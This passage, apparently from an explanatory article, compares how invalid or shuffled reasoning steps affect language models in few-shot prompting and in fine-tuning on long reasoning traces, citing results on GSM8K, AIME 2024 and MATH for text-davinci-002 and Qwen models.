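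The researchers conclude from these results that the structure of a solution matters but the content of its steps matters little. Their conclusion holds when about two thirds of the steps or digits are changed. When only a third of the steps are shuffled, deleted or replaced, accuracy is about the same as with wrong answers or partly random digits. When all the digits are random, accuracy falls far below that of the original model, so content matters a great deal if none of it is right. The averages are also noisy, because a quarter of each comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

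The trained models copied the flaws in their training examples, as text-davinci-002 did with irrelevant and disordered demonstrations. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps referred to earlier steps that didn't exist, or included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

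The effects also rank in a similar order to those in prompts, where invalid steps harmed text-davinci-002 the least and irrelevant rationales the most. The fine-tuned model kept 16% of its gain when all the steps were shuffled and did worse than the original model when all of them were replaced.

#### Why the parallel is only partial

A "step" means something different in each experiment. In the fine-tuning study, another model divided the reasoning wherever there was a change of direction or a check, so a step could be a long passage. Shuffling these passages left the calculations within each one intact, whereas Wang and colleagues' shuffling separated numbers from their descriptions. The fine-tuning study also altered only the reasoning, not the final written solution that followed it.

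Prompting and fine-tuning also differed in what the model had to learn. Answering a GSM8K prompt takes a few lines of arithmetic, which text-davinci-002 could write without examples. Fine-tuning taught Qwen to reason at length and reconsider its work, which it had rarely done before, and its average answer on AIME 2024 grew from 825 tokens to 15,902.

Prompting doesn't seem to produce the same change. When Cheng and colleagues put a few of DeepSeek-R1's solutions into the prompt, Qwen2.5 models didn't start to reflect on their own work. In the fine-tuning study, training Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions did have this effect, and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%.

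Yet fine-tuning may also work partly by eliciting abilities the model already has. According to *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, changing fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as changing all of them. On a set of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned model's single answers were about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original model. So the original model could already solve many of these problems, but not reliably on the first attempt.

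Correct solutions can also make a model worse if they replace a better way of solving problems. Training on short solutions instead of long ones lowered Qwen's score on 500 MATH problems from 84.8% to 70.4%. Using GSM8K's short solutions as examples in prompts had a similar effect on Mathstral.
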